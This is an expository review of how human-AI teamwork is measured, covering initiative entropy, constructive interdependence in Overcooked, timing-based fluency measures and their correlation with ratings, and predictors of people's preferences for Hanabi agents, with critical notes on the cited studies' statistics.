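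Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, measured initiative entropy in 1,482 sessions of data analysis on archaeological questions. Each session had one agent and up to two collaborators, also played by a language model. In some sessions, the team first had to agree on a shared record of who knew what and what evidence the answer needed. With a collaborator who had a researcher's profile, this step raised initiative entropy from 0.37 to 0.69, while the performance score went from 0.68 to 0.64. The standard errors of the performance scores were 0.05 to 0.07, so the drop may be noise, but there is no sign that performance improved. The step probably raised entropy partly because it required everyone to discuss the record.

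In three-member teams, adding both the shared record and a rule that a chosen member must approve certain actions raised initiative entropy from 0.54 to 0.85 and performance from 0.63 to 0.76. In two-member teams, assigning the approvals in advance without a shared record made initiative slightly less even (entropy fell from 0.31 to 0.25 with a data-analysis collaborator and from 0.37 to 0.29 with a researcher), but average performance rose a little. Evenly shared initiative is therefore a poor substitute for measuring performance.

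In *HAS-BENCH*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report initiative entropy and the human intervention rate, which is the human's share of all steps in an interaction. If a person takes 5 of 20 steps, the rate is 25 per cent. The benchmark has 397 tasks in areas such as airline bookings, coding and bargaining, and language models again play the humans.

A higher intervention rate did not mean a larger benefit from having a human on the team. When GPT-4.1 worked on research tasks with a simulated person as an equal partner, the person took 20 per cent of the steps, and the share of tasks solved rose from 13 per cent for the agent alone to 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, solved under 2 per cent of the coding tasks alone and no more with a partner who took 41 per cent of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the bargaining tasks either way, although the simulated person took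 94 per cent of the steps. These models are well behind current ones, but the reason for the pattern still applies, since the rate counts how often a person steps in, whether or not the agent makes use of the help.

Wu and colleagues also tested a setting in which the person volunteered information. This raised the intervention rate from 22 to 27 per cent in coding and from 7 to 14 per cent in research. Initiative entropy hardly changed, going from 0.79 to 0.76 in coding and from 0.95 to 0.96 in research. Compared with equal partnership, the agent solved 27 tasks that it had failed. It also failed 13 that it had solved, often because the information came too early or distracted it. Neither measure separates helpful interventions from harmful ones.

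The benchmark also shows how much the rate depends on what counts as a step. Under equal partnership, GPT-4.1's rate on research tasks is 20 per cent in one of the paper's comparisons and 7 per cent in another. For coding, the rates are 32 and 22 per cent. The two comparisons presumably counted steps differently, so a reader can compare rates within each but not between them.

### When an even split is the wrong target

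An even split of the work makes sense if both partners can do every job equally well. In the DPT-Agent study, Zhang and colleagues paired agents with simple programs that each did a single job: preparing beef, preparing lettuce or assembling burgers. An agent that did only half the work with such a partner would leave orders unfinished. Averaged over 17 language models, DPT-Agent completed 69 per cent of the key events and scored 47 points. ReAct's share was closer to even, at 52 per cent, but it scored only 12 points.

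When paired with people, DPT-Agent contributed about 60 per cent and ReAct about 50, and DPT-Agent's teams again scored higher. An agent that does more than half the work may suit a beginner but irritate an expert. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may prefer partners who do more, in which case balanced contributions would be a poor predictor of satisfaction.

One remedy is to compare the actual split of work with a target other than 50/50. If a planning program finds that a particular pair would score highest with the agent doing 70 per cent of the work, an agent that does 62 per cent is 8 percentage points short of the target, but a balance score would rate 62 per cent as better than 70 because it is closer to 50. The target has to reflect the partners' abilities, so researchers would need to test each person's skill beforehand.

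Counting events also gives easy and difficult ones equal weight. In the burger game, "prepare lettuce" means fetching the lettuce, putting it on the board and chopping it, while "use plate" only means picking up a plate. Suppose that for each beef burger the person cooks the meat and takes it off the pan, and the agent brings the bread, brings the plate and serves. The agent has completed three of the five events, or 60 per cent. If the person's two events take 8 and 6 seconds and the agent's take 3, 2 and 3, the agent did only 8 of the 22 seconds of work, or 36 per cent.

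Weighting events by the time they take solves this problem, but it gives a larger share of the contribution to a player who is needlessly slow with the lettuce. Fixed weights, such as the shortest time in which a practised player can complete each event, avoid this. They still don't account for difficulties other than time, such as remembering the pan while doing something else.

### How constructive interdependence works

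Even a well-weighted contribution rate does not show whether the partners worked together. In the onion-soup version of Overcooked, each soup can be counted as five key events: putting each of the three onions in the pot, putting the soup in a dish, and serving it. The table compares three invented teams that each make ten soups.

| Team | First player's share | Balance (1 − difference) | Items one player left and the other used |
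|---|---|---|---|
| Each player runs a separate pot | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| The first player puts all the onions on a counter, and the second does the rest | 0% | 0.00 | 30 |
| The first player stands idle | 0% | 0.00 | 0 |

The balance score is the same for the player who supplies every onion and the player who does nothing, and it is highest for the two cooks who never interact. The last column is roughly what Biswas and colleagues measure with constructive interdependence.

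Their method first translates the log into STRIPS, a notation introduced in 1971 for automated planning. STRIPS describes the world as a set of facts that are true at a given moment, such as "the counter is empty". It describes an action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can do it, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
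|---|---|---|---|
| Put an onion on the counter | The player holds an onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter; the player's hands are empty | The player holds an onion; the counter is empty |
| Pick up an onion from the counter | The onion is on the counter; the player's hands are empty | The player holds an onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter; the player's hands are empty |

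A program then works through the translated log in three steps:

1. It looks for interdependent pairs of actions. In such a pair, one player's action makes a fact true, and that fact is a precondition of a later action by the other player. Biswas and colleagues call the earlier player the giver and the later one the receiver. An onion, or whatever else passes between them, is the object of the pair.
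2. It checks whether the pair is goal-reaching. It follows the object to the end of the game and asks whether it became part of the goal, such as a soup that the team served.
3. It checks whether the pair is non-looping. The giver must not get the object back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it earlier in that state.

The program counts a pair that passes both checks as a constructive interdependence and the rest as non-constructive. The published formula requires every effect of the giver's action to be a precondition of the receiver's action. This would exclude the onion in the table above, because putting it down also empties the giver's hands. The program uses a workable version that requires only one effect to match a precondition.

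Suppose that player A puts an onion on the counter. What happens next decides how the program counts it.

| What happens next | Result |
|---|---|
| B picks up the onion and cooks it, and the team serves the soup | Constructive |
| B picks up the onion and cooks it, but time runs out before anyone serves the soup | Non-constructive: not goal-reaching |
| B picks up the onion and puts it back, and A takes it again | Non-constructive: looping |
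| A picks it up again | No pair, because both actions are A's |
| Nobody touches it | No pair, but a trigger that B did not take up |

A trigger is an action that could become the first action in a pair. Biswas and colleagues treat a person's triggers as attempts to cooperate and report the percentage for which the agent did not complete the pair.

### What Biswas and colleagues found

The study tested four agents, FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, built to play with partners they had never met. Training for each agent first produced a varied population of partners, and the agent then practised with them to earn as high a score as possible. The methods differ mainly in how they make the population varied. MEP, for instance, rewards partners for behaving differently from one another, and HSP includes partners with their own preferences, such as for particular jobs.

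The agents played in Forced Coordination, which requires cooperation, and in Counter Circuit, where it is optional. Each agent played with a copy of itself, with a program that followed a fixed cooperative strategy, with a learned model of human play, and with people.

In the Counter Circuit test with the cooperative program, the program kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook. HSP and FCP never used one successfully and scored nothing over 50 games. COLE averaged 0.60 constructive exchanges, compared with 4.4 if both players had followed the strategy. MEP averaged 0.83 according to the paper's table and 1.83 according to its text, out of a possible 6.6. COLE ignored 89 per cent of the offered onions and MEP ignored 76 per cent.

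The difference between score and cooperation is clearest in the games with the learned model of human play. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored 160 points with 4.5 constructive exchanges and MEP scored 140 with 1.05, while COLE and FCP each scored 100, with 7.5 and 6.0 exchanges respectively. The two highest-scoring agents cooperated least. The figures for MEP may be wrong, since the paper gives exactly the same numbers of constructive exchanges for MEP's games with a copy of itself, but the contrast between HSP and COLE does not depend on them.

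For the games with people, Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 university students aged 18 to 31, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. Nearly two thirds had never played Overcooked. After a practice round with a scripted partner, the participants played 16 rounds with the trained agents and answered six questions after each one. The table gives the averages.

| | COLE | MEP | HSP | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
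| Counter Circuit: score | 76 | 50 | 41 | 23 |
| Counter Circuit: constructive exchanges | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Counter Circuit: non-constructive exchanges | 6.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Counter Circuit: person's triggers not taken up | 70% | 82% | 81% | 98% |
| Forced Coordination: score | 57 | 44 | 61 | 35 |
| Forced Coordination: constructive exchanges | 11.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Forced Coordination: non-constructive exchanges | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
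| Forced Coordination: person's triggers not taken up | 38% | 40% | 41% | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, the number of constructive exchanges is almost exactly one fifth of the score for every agent, because each soup earns 20 points and requires four exchanges to pass three onions and a dish across the counter. The strong correlation between score and cooperation in this kitchen therefore results largely from its layout, and the count gives little information beyond the score.

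In Counter Circuit, the count of constructive exchanges does add information, but it needs adjusting for output. COLE's teams had the most exchanges, partly because they made the most soup. Converting scores at 20 points a soup, they made about 3.8 soups and averaged half an exchange per soup, while FCP's teams made about 1.1 soups and averaged 0.9 exchanges per soup. FCP looks the least cooperative by its refusals but has the higher rate of exchanges per soup, although that rate is uncertain because its teams made so few soups. All the teams were far below the three exchanges per soup of a pair that passes every onion.

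Biswas and colleagues conclude that agents which learn only from the score do not respond to partners who try to cooperate. The percentages of triggers not taken up support this but overstate it, because players who put something down are not always offering it. They may leave an onion on the counter to free their hands for a dish. Some items also remain unused when the round ends. Even in Forced Coordination, where the agent had to use what the person supplied, it did not take up about 40 per cent of the triggers. The gap between that figure and the 70 to 98 per cent in Counter Circuit is better evidence of unresponsive agents than the higher percentages alone.

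The questionnaire asked, among other things, whether the partner had responded to the participant's attempts to work together and whether the partner had made such attempts itself. The average answers for Counter Circuit were 3.33 and 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 5, both significantly above the neutral midpoint of 3, even though the agents had left most of their onions on the counter. Participants rated the agents as more responsive in Forced Coordination.

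The researchers take this as a weakness of relying on ratings alone. They also acknowledge that not every participant wanted to cooperate, and someone who prefers to run a pot alone may think well of a partner who does the same. The evidence that the ratings were above neutral is weaker than the published significance tests suggest, because the tests appear to treat 169 ratings from at most 31 people as independent. A few generous raters could account for much of the difference from neutral.

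Finally, Biswas and colleagues added the measure to the training of FCP, MEP and HSP, giving agents the usual reward plus 0.3 times a reward for constructive exchanges. Over 5 million training steps, constructive exchanges rose steadily for these agents but stayed almost flat for agents with the ordinary reward. The two groups scored about the same. These results come from training, not from games with people. An agent with this reward could also learn to pass onions that its partner could have fetched more quickly. The goal-reaching and non-looping checks would not catch this, because the onion still ends up in a soup and never goes back.

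### What the measure needs and what it misses

The method works only if someone can describe the task in symbols. For each new task, a researcher has to list the relevant facts, write code that detects them in the log, and specify the preconditions and effects of every action. This is manageable in Overcooked, where players handle objects with one button that can do only about ten things. For a robot and a person at a workbench, software would first have to recognise from video that a part is ready to use. In a conversation, where one remark may make another possible, the preconditions are often unclear.

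The results then depend on how the researcher writes the description. Biswas and colleagues illustrate this with a search-and-rescue task in which firefighters and nurses look for victims in a burning house. A nurse needs 20 steps to treat a victim with a medical kit, or 100 if the room is on fire. A firefighter who puts out the fire helps the nurse, but the nurse could treat the victim without this help, so the method counts it only if the researcher defines fast treatment as a separate action that requires the fire to be out. Under the strict definition, the exchange would also fail the goal-reaching check unless the researcher listed the extinguished fire as a goal, because the original goal is only to treat victims.

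The non-looping check can also reject useful help. Suppose a nurse hands a medical kit to a teammate to free their own hands, takes it back and then treats a victim with it. The method discards the exchange because the kit returned to the nurse in the same state. Biswas and colleagues propose recording in the kit's state that the nurse passed it on only temporarily. That would work, but the researcher has to decide case by case which loops were useful, which brings back some of the subjective judgement the count was supposed to avoid.

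The count leaves out cooperation in which nothing passes between the partners, such as stepping aside in a narrow corridor, leaving the second pot to the other player, or choosing the order that the partner has not started. A pair that divides the kitchen sensibly can have no constructive exchanges. In a layout where both players can reach everything, dividing the kitchen may be the best way to play, so a low count is no reason to rate the agent poorly.

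The count also doesn't measure time. An onion that the partner collects after one second counts the same as one that lies on the counter for 40 seconds. Resource delay measures this wait, and researchers can compute it from the same pairs of actions, since the program has already identified the giver, the receiver and the object.

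## Do delays and idle time predict how fluent a team seems?

Only a few studies have collected both timing measures and fluency ratings on the same teams, and their results conflict. If timing measures capture fluency, teams with shorter delays should get higher ratings, and many researchers assume that they do. Felip and colleagues, for example, judged the fluency of their box-packing teams from functional delay and idle times alone, citing Hoffman for strong correlations between such measures and people's ratings.

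### Hoffman's simulated teams

For the 2019 paper, Hoffman made videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns handling objects in a shared workspace. People watched the videos online and rated how fluent the teams looked, and Hoffman compared the ratings with the four timing measures. According to Isaacson and colleagues, functional delay correlated most strongly with the ratings. Human idle time also correlated significantly, but agent idle time and concurrent activity did not. The phrase "idle times" in the paper by Felip and colleagues is therefore too broad, because it includes agent idle time.

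Based on Hoffman's results, Weiss and colleagues predict that fluency ratings in their own study will fall as functional delay increases and rise as human idle time increases. The second prediction is surprising because it means that a team looks more fluent when the person does less. Hoffman tentatively suggested that viewers may like to see the person get a rest.

The result for concurrent activity may not apply to other tasks. When partners take turns, they are active together only if one starts before the other has finished, so concurrent activity can vary only a little. Isaacson and colleagues expect it to matter more in tasks where partners can work side by side.

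### Videos of a real robot

Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot arm and a person at a shared table. They made five sets of three videos. Four sets were each meant to vary one timing measure, and the other varied both concurrent activity and shared idle time. About 50 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, rated each set. Each person watched two sets, so there were about 128 viewers. After each video, they rated Hoffman's eight statements on a six-point scale.

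The researchers analysed each statement separately and reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares two assumptions, here that the ratings differ between the three videos and that they do not. A factor of 5 means the answers are five times as likely if the ratings differ, and 0.2 means they are five times as likely if the ratings do not. Values near 1 favour neither assumption, and a value above 10 counts as strong evidence that the ratings differ. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that timing made no difference.

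The table lists every statement with a factor above 1.

| What varied | Values in the three videos (% of task time) | Viewers | Statements with a factor above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | 86.0, 82.8, 73.4 | 49 | The human was the most important member (6.7) |
| Functional delay | 7.7, 1.7, −5.0 | 53 | The robot was uncooperative (1.5); the robot contributed to the fluency (1.5) |
| Agent idle time | 52.7, 49.7, 44.4 | 51 | The team worked fluently together (2.1); the robot was uncooperative (1.2) |
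| Concurrent activity | 28.2, 36.4, 48.8 | 51 | The team worked fluently together (18.5) |
| Resource delay | 24.0, 18.0, 5.8 | 52 | The team worked fluently together (2.1) |

The evidence favoured no difference between the videos in 33 of the 40 comparisons (eight statements for each of five sets). Some of that evidence was strong, with Bayes factors as low as 0.07. Five of the other seven factors were between 1.2 and 2.1, too close to 1 to give much evidence of a difference.

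The factor of 6.7 is larger but has little to do with fluency. Viewers were more likely to agree that the human was the most important team member when the human was busier. Hoffman had found that this statement was the weakest of the eight and correlated with none of the timing measures. He suggested dropping it. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, followed that advice and used the other seven.

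The factor of 18.5 is the study's best evidence that timing affects how fluent a team looks. Viewers agreed more strongly that the team worked fluently together when both partners were busy at the same time for longer. But idle time fell as this overlap rose, so viewers may have been responding to the reduced idleness instead.

Ratings on the same statement also improved slightly when the robot was idle less and when resource delay was shorter. They did not change with functional delay or human idle time, the two measures that predicted ratings in Hoffman's study. So on the statement closest to fluency, Weiss and colleagues found nearly the reverse of Hoffman's result, though they describe their findings as consistent with the earlier work. Functional delay is a partial exception, since it slightly affected ratings on two statements about the robot.

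The paper also describes Hoffman's result for human idle time in two incompatible ways. The background section reports a significant correlation, and the hypothesis is that teams with more human idle time will seem more fluent. The summary then says the new data mostly support "previous findings that human idle time does not significantly impact" the ratings. Isaacson and colleagues also report a significant correlation, so the mistake is probably in the summary. Anyone who reads only the summary will think the two studies agree on human idle time, but the second did not reproduce the first's correlation.

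### Ratings from people who took part

Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023), in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, collected ratings from the people who worked with the robot. Thirty students and researchers repeatedly took an object from a robot arm of the same model that Weiss and colleagues had filmed. Participants adjusted five settings, which were the robot's speed, three coordinates for the place where it offered the object, and the force needed to pull the object free. As in an eye test, the robot performed two handovers that differed in one setting, the participant picked the better one, and the robot tried another value. This took about 19 choices and 10 to 12 minutes.

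The researchers compared the timing of five handovers before the tuning with five afterwards. Functional delay and robot idle time fell significantly, and human idle time rose significantly. Concurrent activity, which was negligible in this task, did not change. At the end, participants gave an average of 5.28 out of 7 to the statement that they and the robot worked together fluently, and 5.59 to the statement that the fluency of the handovers had improved.

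These ratings were high but unrelated to the size of the timing changes. The correlation with felt fluency was −0.092 for the change in functional delay and 0.096 for the change in human idle time. Gupte and colleagues conclude that fluency improved objectively but that not everyone could perceive the improvement. They suggest this is because the robot began each handover without waiting for a signal, and they cite earlier work in which people judged such robots inconsistently.

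The weak correlation has other possible explanations. The ratings cover a session of nearly 60 handovers, including all the options that participants had rejected, but the timing data cover only ten. The study had no group that practised without tuning the robot, so some of the improvement in timing may be due to practice. With 30 people, a correlation of 0.096 is compatible with a true value between about −0.27 and 0.44, which rules out a strong link but not a moderate one.

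Timing and ratings agreed better when Zhao and colleagues compared the MESH agent with another agent in Overcooked. After each round, participants rated four statements: that they and their partner coordinated well, that their coordination improved during the round, that the partner understood what they were trying to do, and that they could predict the partner. The table shows how the results with MESH differed from those with the other agent.

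| Kitchen | Agent idle time | Concurrent activity | Fluency rating | Preferred agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Lower | Higher | Higher | No clear preference |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Lower | Higher | Higher | No clear preference |
| Forced Coordination | Lower | Higher | Higher | MESH |
| Counter Circuit | Lower | Higher | No significant difference | No clear preference |
| Coordination Ring | Lower | No significant difference | No significant difference | Comparison agent |

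Concurrent activity matched the ratings in four of the five kitchens. Both rose in three, and neither changed significantly in Coordination Ring. Agent idle time predicted the ratings less well, because it fell in all five. In Coordination Ring, people preferred the agent that stood still longer.

The two agents also differed much more on the timing measures than on the ratings. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for agent idle time, 0.50 for concurrent activity, 0.34 for human idle time and 0.16 for the ratings. A researcher with only the timing data would expect players to notice a larger improvement than they reported.

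Zhao and colleagues compared agents but did not report correlations, so it is unclear whether the players who waited least also gave the highest ratings. The four statements are also more about understanding than timing. MESH adapts to its partner's strategy, which may have made it seem more predictable and also reduced the gaps, without the gaps affecting anyone's opinion.

Task duration is an even more common stand-in for fluency than idle time, but it predicted fluency ratings no better in *Haptic Communication in Human-Human and Human-Robot Co-Manipulation* (Allen, Rogers and Short, 2025). Thirty-four people moved a board along set paths, once with another person and once with a robot. One partner knew the path and led, while the other followed, and human followers wore a blindfold. Participants rated fluency from 1 to 5 after each trial. The correlation between the rating and the time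 taken was −0.1 when two people worked together and −0.24 when a person led the robot, and neither was significant.

Allen and colleagues propose measuring how smoothly the board moves instead. Using a motion sensor on the board, they found that acceleration changed less in trials that people rated as more fluent, with a correlation of −0.133 (p = 0.006). Even if this correlation is accurate, smoothness accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. The p-value is also doubtful, because a correlation this weak needs about 420 data points to reach p = 0.006, and there were only 140 usable trials. The researchers may have counted the three directions of movement as separate observations. With 140 data points, the result would not be significant.

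### Whether human idle time is rest or waste

Researchers interpret Hoffman's finding about human idle time in opposite ways. Gupte and colleagues cite it when counting a rise in human idle time as a gain in fluency, while Zhao and colleagues cite the same paper and count a fall as a gain. *Grip-that-there* and *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, in which a robot clears away blood while a surgeon operates, also treat low idle time as a sign of good collaboration.

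The choice of convention affects whether a result counts as an improvement. Gupte and colleagues report that human idle time and functional delay both improved after the tuning. Under Zhao and colleagues' convention, one would have improved and the other worsened.

Under the turn-taking formulas, human idle time can rise even as a team becomes better timed. Suppose that in each round of a handover task the person acts for 6 seconds, the robot acts for 6 seconds and the delays total 2 seconds. The person is idle for 8 of the 14 seconds, or 57 per cent. After tuning, the person can take the object more easily and needs only 4 seconds, while the delays shrink to 1 second. The person is now idle for 7 of 11 seconds, or 64 per cent. Functional delay falls from 14 to 9 per cent, and robot idle time falls from 57 to 45 per cent. These invented figures reproduce all three changes that Gupte and colleagues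 found. The person waits one second less per round, but their idle share rises because their own part of the job became quicker.

Human idle time is high when someone keeps starting late or when the person has less to do than the robot. Viewers who care about punctuality would mark a team down for late starts but not for giving the person a short job. Human idle time will therefore correlate negatively with fluency ratings in a study with many late-starting teams, but the correlation may disappear or become positive if the person has little to do in many of the teams. Late starts alone could not have produced Hoffman's pattern, since they raise functional delay and human idle time together. The length of the partners' turns probably varied as well.

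Whether a pause feels like rest also depends on the job. A player in a one-minute game loses points by standing still, while someone who packs boxes all day may be glad of a few seconds. Recording why a person is idle can help researchers tell rest from wasted time. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), researchers marked the moments in more than 400 videos when people paused although they could have moved. Two people did the marking and agreed well on the clips both had seen (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86). Subtracting these pauses from all idle time would leave the time when the person had to wait, which is a better candidate for wasted time. The pauses themselves may be hesitation or rest.

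### Possible reasons for the weak link

Isaacson and colleagues predicted that people might mind an idle robot much more when working with it than when watching a simulation. Viewers lose nothing when a robot is late, and they may be looking at the wrong partner. The results so far only partly support this prediction. Players in the Overcooked study gave higher ratings in most of the kitchens where timing improved, but participants in the handover study did not, so taking part is not enough to make people sensitive to timing.

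A person's role in the team also affects their rating. In the experiment by Allen and colleagues, after two people moved a board together, leaders gave an average rating of 4.3 and followers 3.7. With the robot, leaders gave 2.6 and followers 3.3. Leading an unresponsive robot is frustrating in a way that following one is not, and a single timing figure for the team cannot match both opinions. None of these studies had outsiders rate the same sessions as the participants. Showing outsiders recordings of sessions that participants have already rated would test the prediction directly.

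Small differences in timing may also go unnoticed. In a one-minute task, the change in agent idle time between Weiss and colleagues' videos would be about five seconds, spread over several turns. The set of videos with the largest change, 21 percentage points of concurrent activity, produced the clearest difference in ratings. But the size of the change doesn't fully explain the ratings, because resource delay changed by 18 points and agent idle time by only 8, yet both had the same weak effect on the rating for working fluently together.

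The handover study gives a better idea of what people notice. After the tuning, participants compared their own handover with a slightly altered one and tried to identify their own. They were right about 75 per cent of the time when the speed differed by 0.1 or 0.2 metres a second, 58 per cent when the force differed and 53 per cent when the location did, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People can therefore detect modest changes in speed, at least when they compare two handovers directly, which is much easier than rating a whole session from memory.

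A study can also be too small to detect a real effect. In the pilot study *Is there Really an Effect of Time Delays on Perceived Fluency*, Stedtler, Fantasia and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that fluency ratings fell after a robot's delays, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. They suggest a larger study, with more statistical power, to determine whether delays have an effect.

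People may also notice a delay only when it blocks them. Isaacson and colleagues proposed resource delay because they suspected that people become frustrated when they have to stop because of the robot. In the handover study, much of the robot's idle time came from waiting for the person to take the object. The tuning shortened that wait, but it had never held the person up, so they had little reason to feel the improvement. Weiss and colleagues recommend paying most attention to the moments when the human depends on the robot. Their evidence is thin, resting mainly on the factor of 2.1 for resource delay. A stronger test would make the robot equally late in two versions of a task, one in which the person has something else to do in the meantime and one in which they can only wait. If blocking matters, the ratings will differ between the two versions.

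Finally, the shortest delay may not be the best one. A Disney Research study varied the speed and reaction time of a bear-headed robot during handovers with people. They rated the robot's social qualities more highly when it had a short delay, similar to a human's reaction time, than when it had no delay or a long one. These were not fluency ratings, but a similar pattern for fluency would explain some of the weak results. An ordinary correlation measures how closely data fit a straight line, so if ratings rise and then fall as the delay grows, it can be close to zero even though timing matters a great deal.

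Weiss and colleagues found a hint of such a pattern with their functional delay videos. Viewers found the robot less uncooperative when it was nearly on time than when it was late, but the robot that started early did not differ clearly from either. In *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking*, people played tic-tac-toe against a humanoid robot that made its moves after 0, 4 or 10 seconds. The researchers expected people to take the 4-second delay for a thinking pause and become more engaged. If people read pauses this way, the best delay will depend on how difficult the robot's decision seems, so no single target will suit every task.

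### Heart signals

In one experiment, 24 people sorted materials with a robot, either in turns or at the same time. The researchers also varied how much of the work the person did. People who worked at the same time as the robot were idle less and rated the interaction as significantly more fluent. This supports the view that human idle time is waste, and the ratings came from people who took part rather than from observers.

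Fluency ratings also rose when the person had more of the work to do. Both changes coincided with changes in heart rhythm, including an 11.6 per cent increase in slow variations in heart rate. A machine-learning model predicted fluency ratings from these signals with 90 per cent accuracy.

Differences in workload could explain some or all of that figure. People who do more of the sorting move more, and movement itself changes heart rhythm. These people also gave higher fluency ratings, so a model could predict the ratings from workload without detecting how well the partners coordinated their actions. To rule this out, researchers would have to keep the person's workload the same and vary only the robot's timing. People in the experiment also differed in which way of working they preferred, so a model trained on one group may not work for another.

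## Do scores and agent behaviour predict how people rate a teammate?

Developers usually train game-playing agents to earn a high team score, assuming that people will want the best scorer as a teammate. This holds fairly well when one agent plays much better than the others. Among agents of similar skill, the score predicts ratings poorly, and other things matter more, such as whether the agent makes obvious mistakes or whether people can tell it what to do.

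### Team scores and ratings in Hanabi

In 2021, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had people play Hanabi with two agents. SmartBot follows hand-written rules based on human conventions, and Other-Play learned the game by trial and error. Teams scored about the same with either agent, but people did not prefer the learned one. The study left open whether people would ever prefer a learned agent, and what would predict that preference.

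*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) examined both questions with 241 people and eight agents. RandomBot makes random legal moves, and SmartBot and HolmesBot follow rules. The other five learned to play. They were Other-Play, Any-Play and three versions of an Off-Belief agent, which is trained to rely on what the game reveals instead of on codes shared with a partner.

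Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. They earned a dollar for each point of their average score. After each set of four games they rated eight statements, and the researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating. The six were about good teamwork, understanding the agent, being understood by it, trusting it, finding it predictable, and expecting the team to do well in a future game. The last one is about performance, so some correlation with the score is built into the rating.

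Across all eight agents, the team score correlated only modestly with the teamwork rating, at 0.35, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in ratings. Without RandomBot, the correlation was 0.20, or 4 per cent of the variation, and teams that scored five points more rated their agent only about one point higher on average, on a rating with a maximum of 35.

RandomBot makes such a difference because both its scores and its ratings were very low. It averaged 1.2 points when it played with a copy of itself, while every other agent averaged more than 20. One such outlier produces a correlation even if scores don't predict ratings among the other agents. The figures without RandomBot are therefore more useful for choosing between competent agents.

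Siu and colleagues also looked for measures that need no human players. They had the agents play 125 games with each of the other agents in a larger pool and computed ten measures from the logs. The table gives the correlation of each measure with people's teamwork ratings.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person who gave the rating | 0.35 | 0.20 |
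| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same kind | Not available | 0.23 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Variety of move-and-response pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Context independence | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
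| Discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Plays a card it knows is unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Plays a card it knows is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

In this study, an agent's score with unrelated agents was a misleading guide to how it would do with people, though many developers treat it as the best available stand-in. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest averages with unrelated agents (16.4 and 16.1 points), while the three Off-Belief agents scored between 12.5 and 14.8. But people scored more points with the Off-Belief agents than with Other-Play and Any-Play. They also gave the Off-Belief agents some of the highest ratings, which shows that a learned agent can be more popular than a rule-based one. Team scores with people agreed with the ratings, and scores with other agents did not predict either. The researchers acknowledge that a different pool of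 agents might have given a different result.

They also conclude that an agent's scores with other AI predict a person's rating better than its scores with people do. The evidence for this is weak. With RandomBot excluded, an agent's score with a copy of itself predicted ratings slightly less well than its score with the person did (0.17 against 0.20). The comparison is also uneven, because the scores with other AI are averages over many games, while each person's score comes from three games and depends heavily on the cards dealt. A fairer test would compare the AI-only averages with each agent's average score over everyone who played with it.

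### Variety and instantaneous coordination

In two-player Hanabi, a player has 20 possible moves: five cards to play, five to discard, and ten hints to give (five colours and five numbers). The variety of moves in the table is the entropy of an agent's moves, which is highest if the agent makes all 20 equally often. The variety of move-and-response pairs is the entropy of the 400 possible pairs of one player's move and the other's reply.

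Among the seven competent agents, people preferred those with more varied moves. But RandomBot has the most varied moves and the lowest rating, so including it makes the correlation slightly negative. Variety is therefore a sign of good play only in agents that already play sensibly. The researchers also doubt that the preference for variety would carry over to other tasks, since a factory worker may well want a robot that does the same thing every time.

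Instantaneous coordination is how much knowing one player's move helps predict the other player's next move, measured as mutual information. Suppose one player gives a hint on half of their turns and discards a card on the other half, and the partner always responds by playing a card or giving a hint.

| Partner | Plays a card after a hint | Plays a card after a discard | Instantaneous coordination |
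|---|---|---|---|
| Always responds the same way | 100% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Usually responds the same way | 75% | 25% | 0.13 |
| Pays no attention | 50% | 50% | 0 |

These invented values use natural logarithms, as the published values appear to. RandomBot scored 0.02, the Off-Belief agents 0.16 to 0.33, Other-Play and SmartBot about 0.36, and Any-Play and HolmesBot about 0.45.

The researchers expected ratings to rise with this measure and then fall, because a partner who never responds is useless, but one who reacts to every move may be neglecting plans that take several turns. They fitted an upside-down U to the data, and it matched the ratings better than any of the straight lines fitted to the other measures. People rated the agents in the middle of the range highest and liked Any-Play and HolmesBot about as little as RandomBot. However, a curve is more flexible than a straight line, which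 gives it an advantage in this comparison, particularly with only eight agents. The researchers also expect the best value to change with the task and the strategy, so a developer could not simply train an agent to reach 0.3.

Context independence measures how consistently a move goes with the same situation. Hanabi players have far more to communicate than they have moves, so a move's meaning has to depend on context. For example, a good player's hint about a new card may mean "play this now", while the same hint about an old card may mean "keep this". The negative correlation (−0.22) fits this, because it means people tended to give lower ratings to agents whose moves depended less on the state of the game.

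No measure had a correlation above 0.33 with people's ratings once RandomBot was removed. Many of the measures are also correlated with each other, and a model that included all of them gave unstable results. We can't tell from these data whether people care about, say, variety itself or about some other quality of the agents that have it.

### Obvious mistakes

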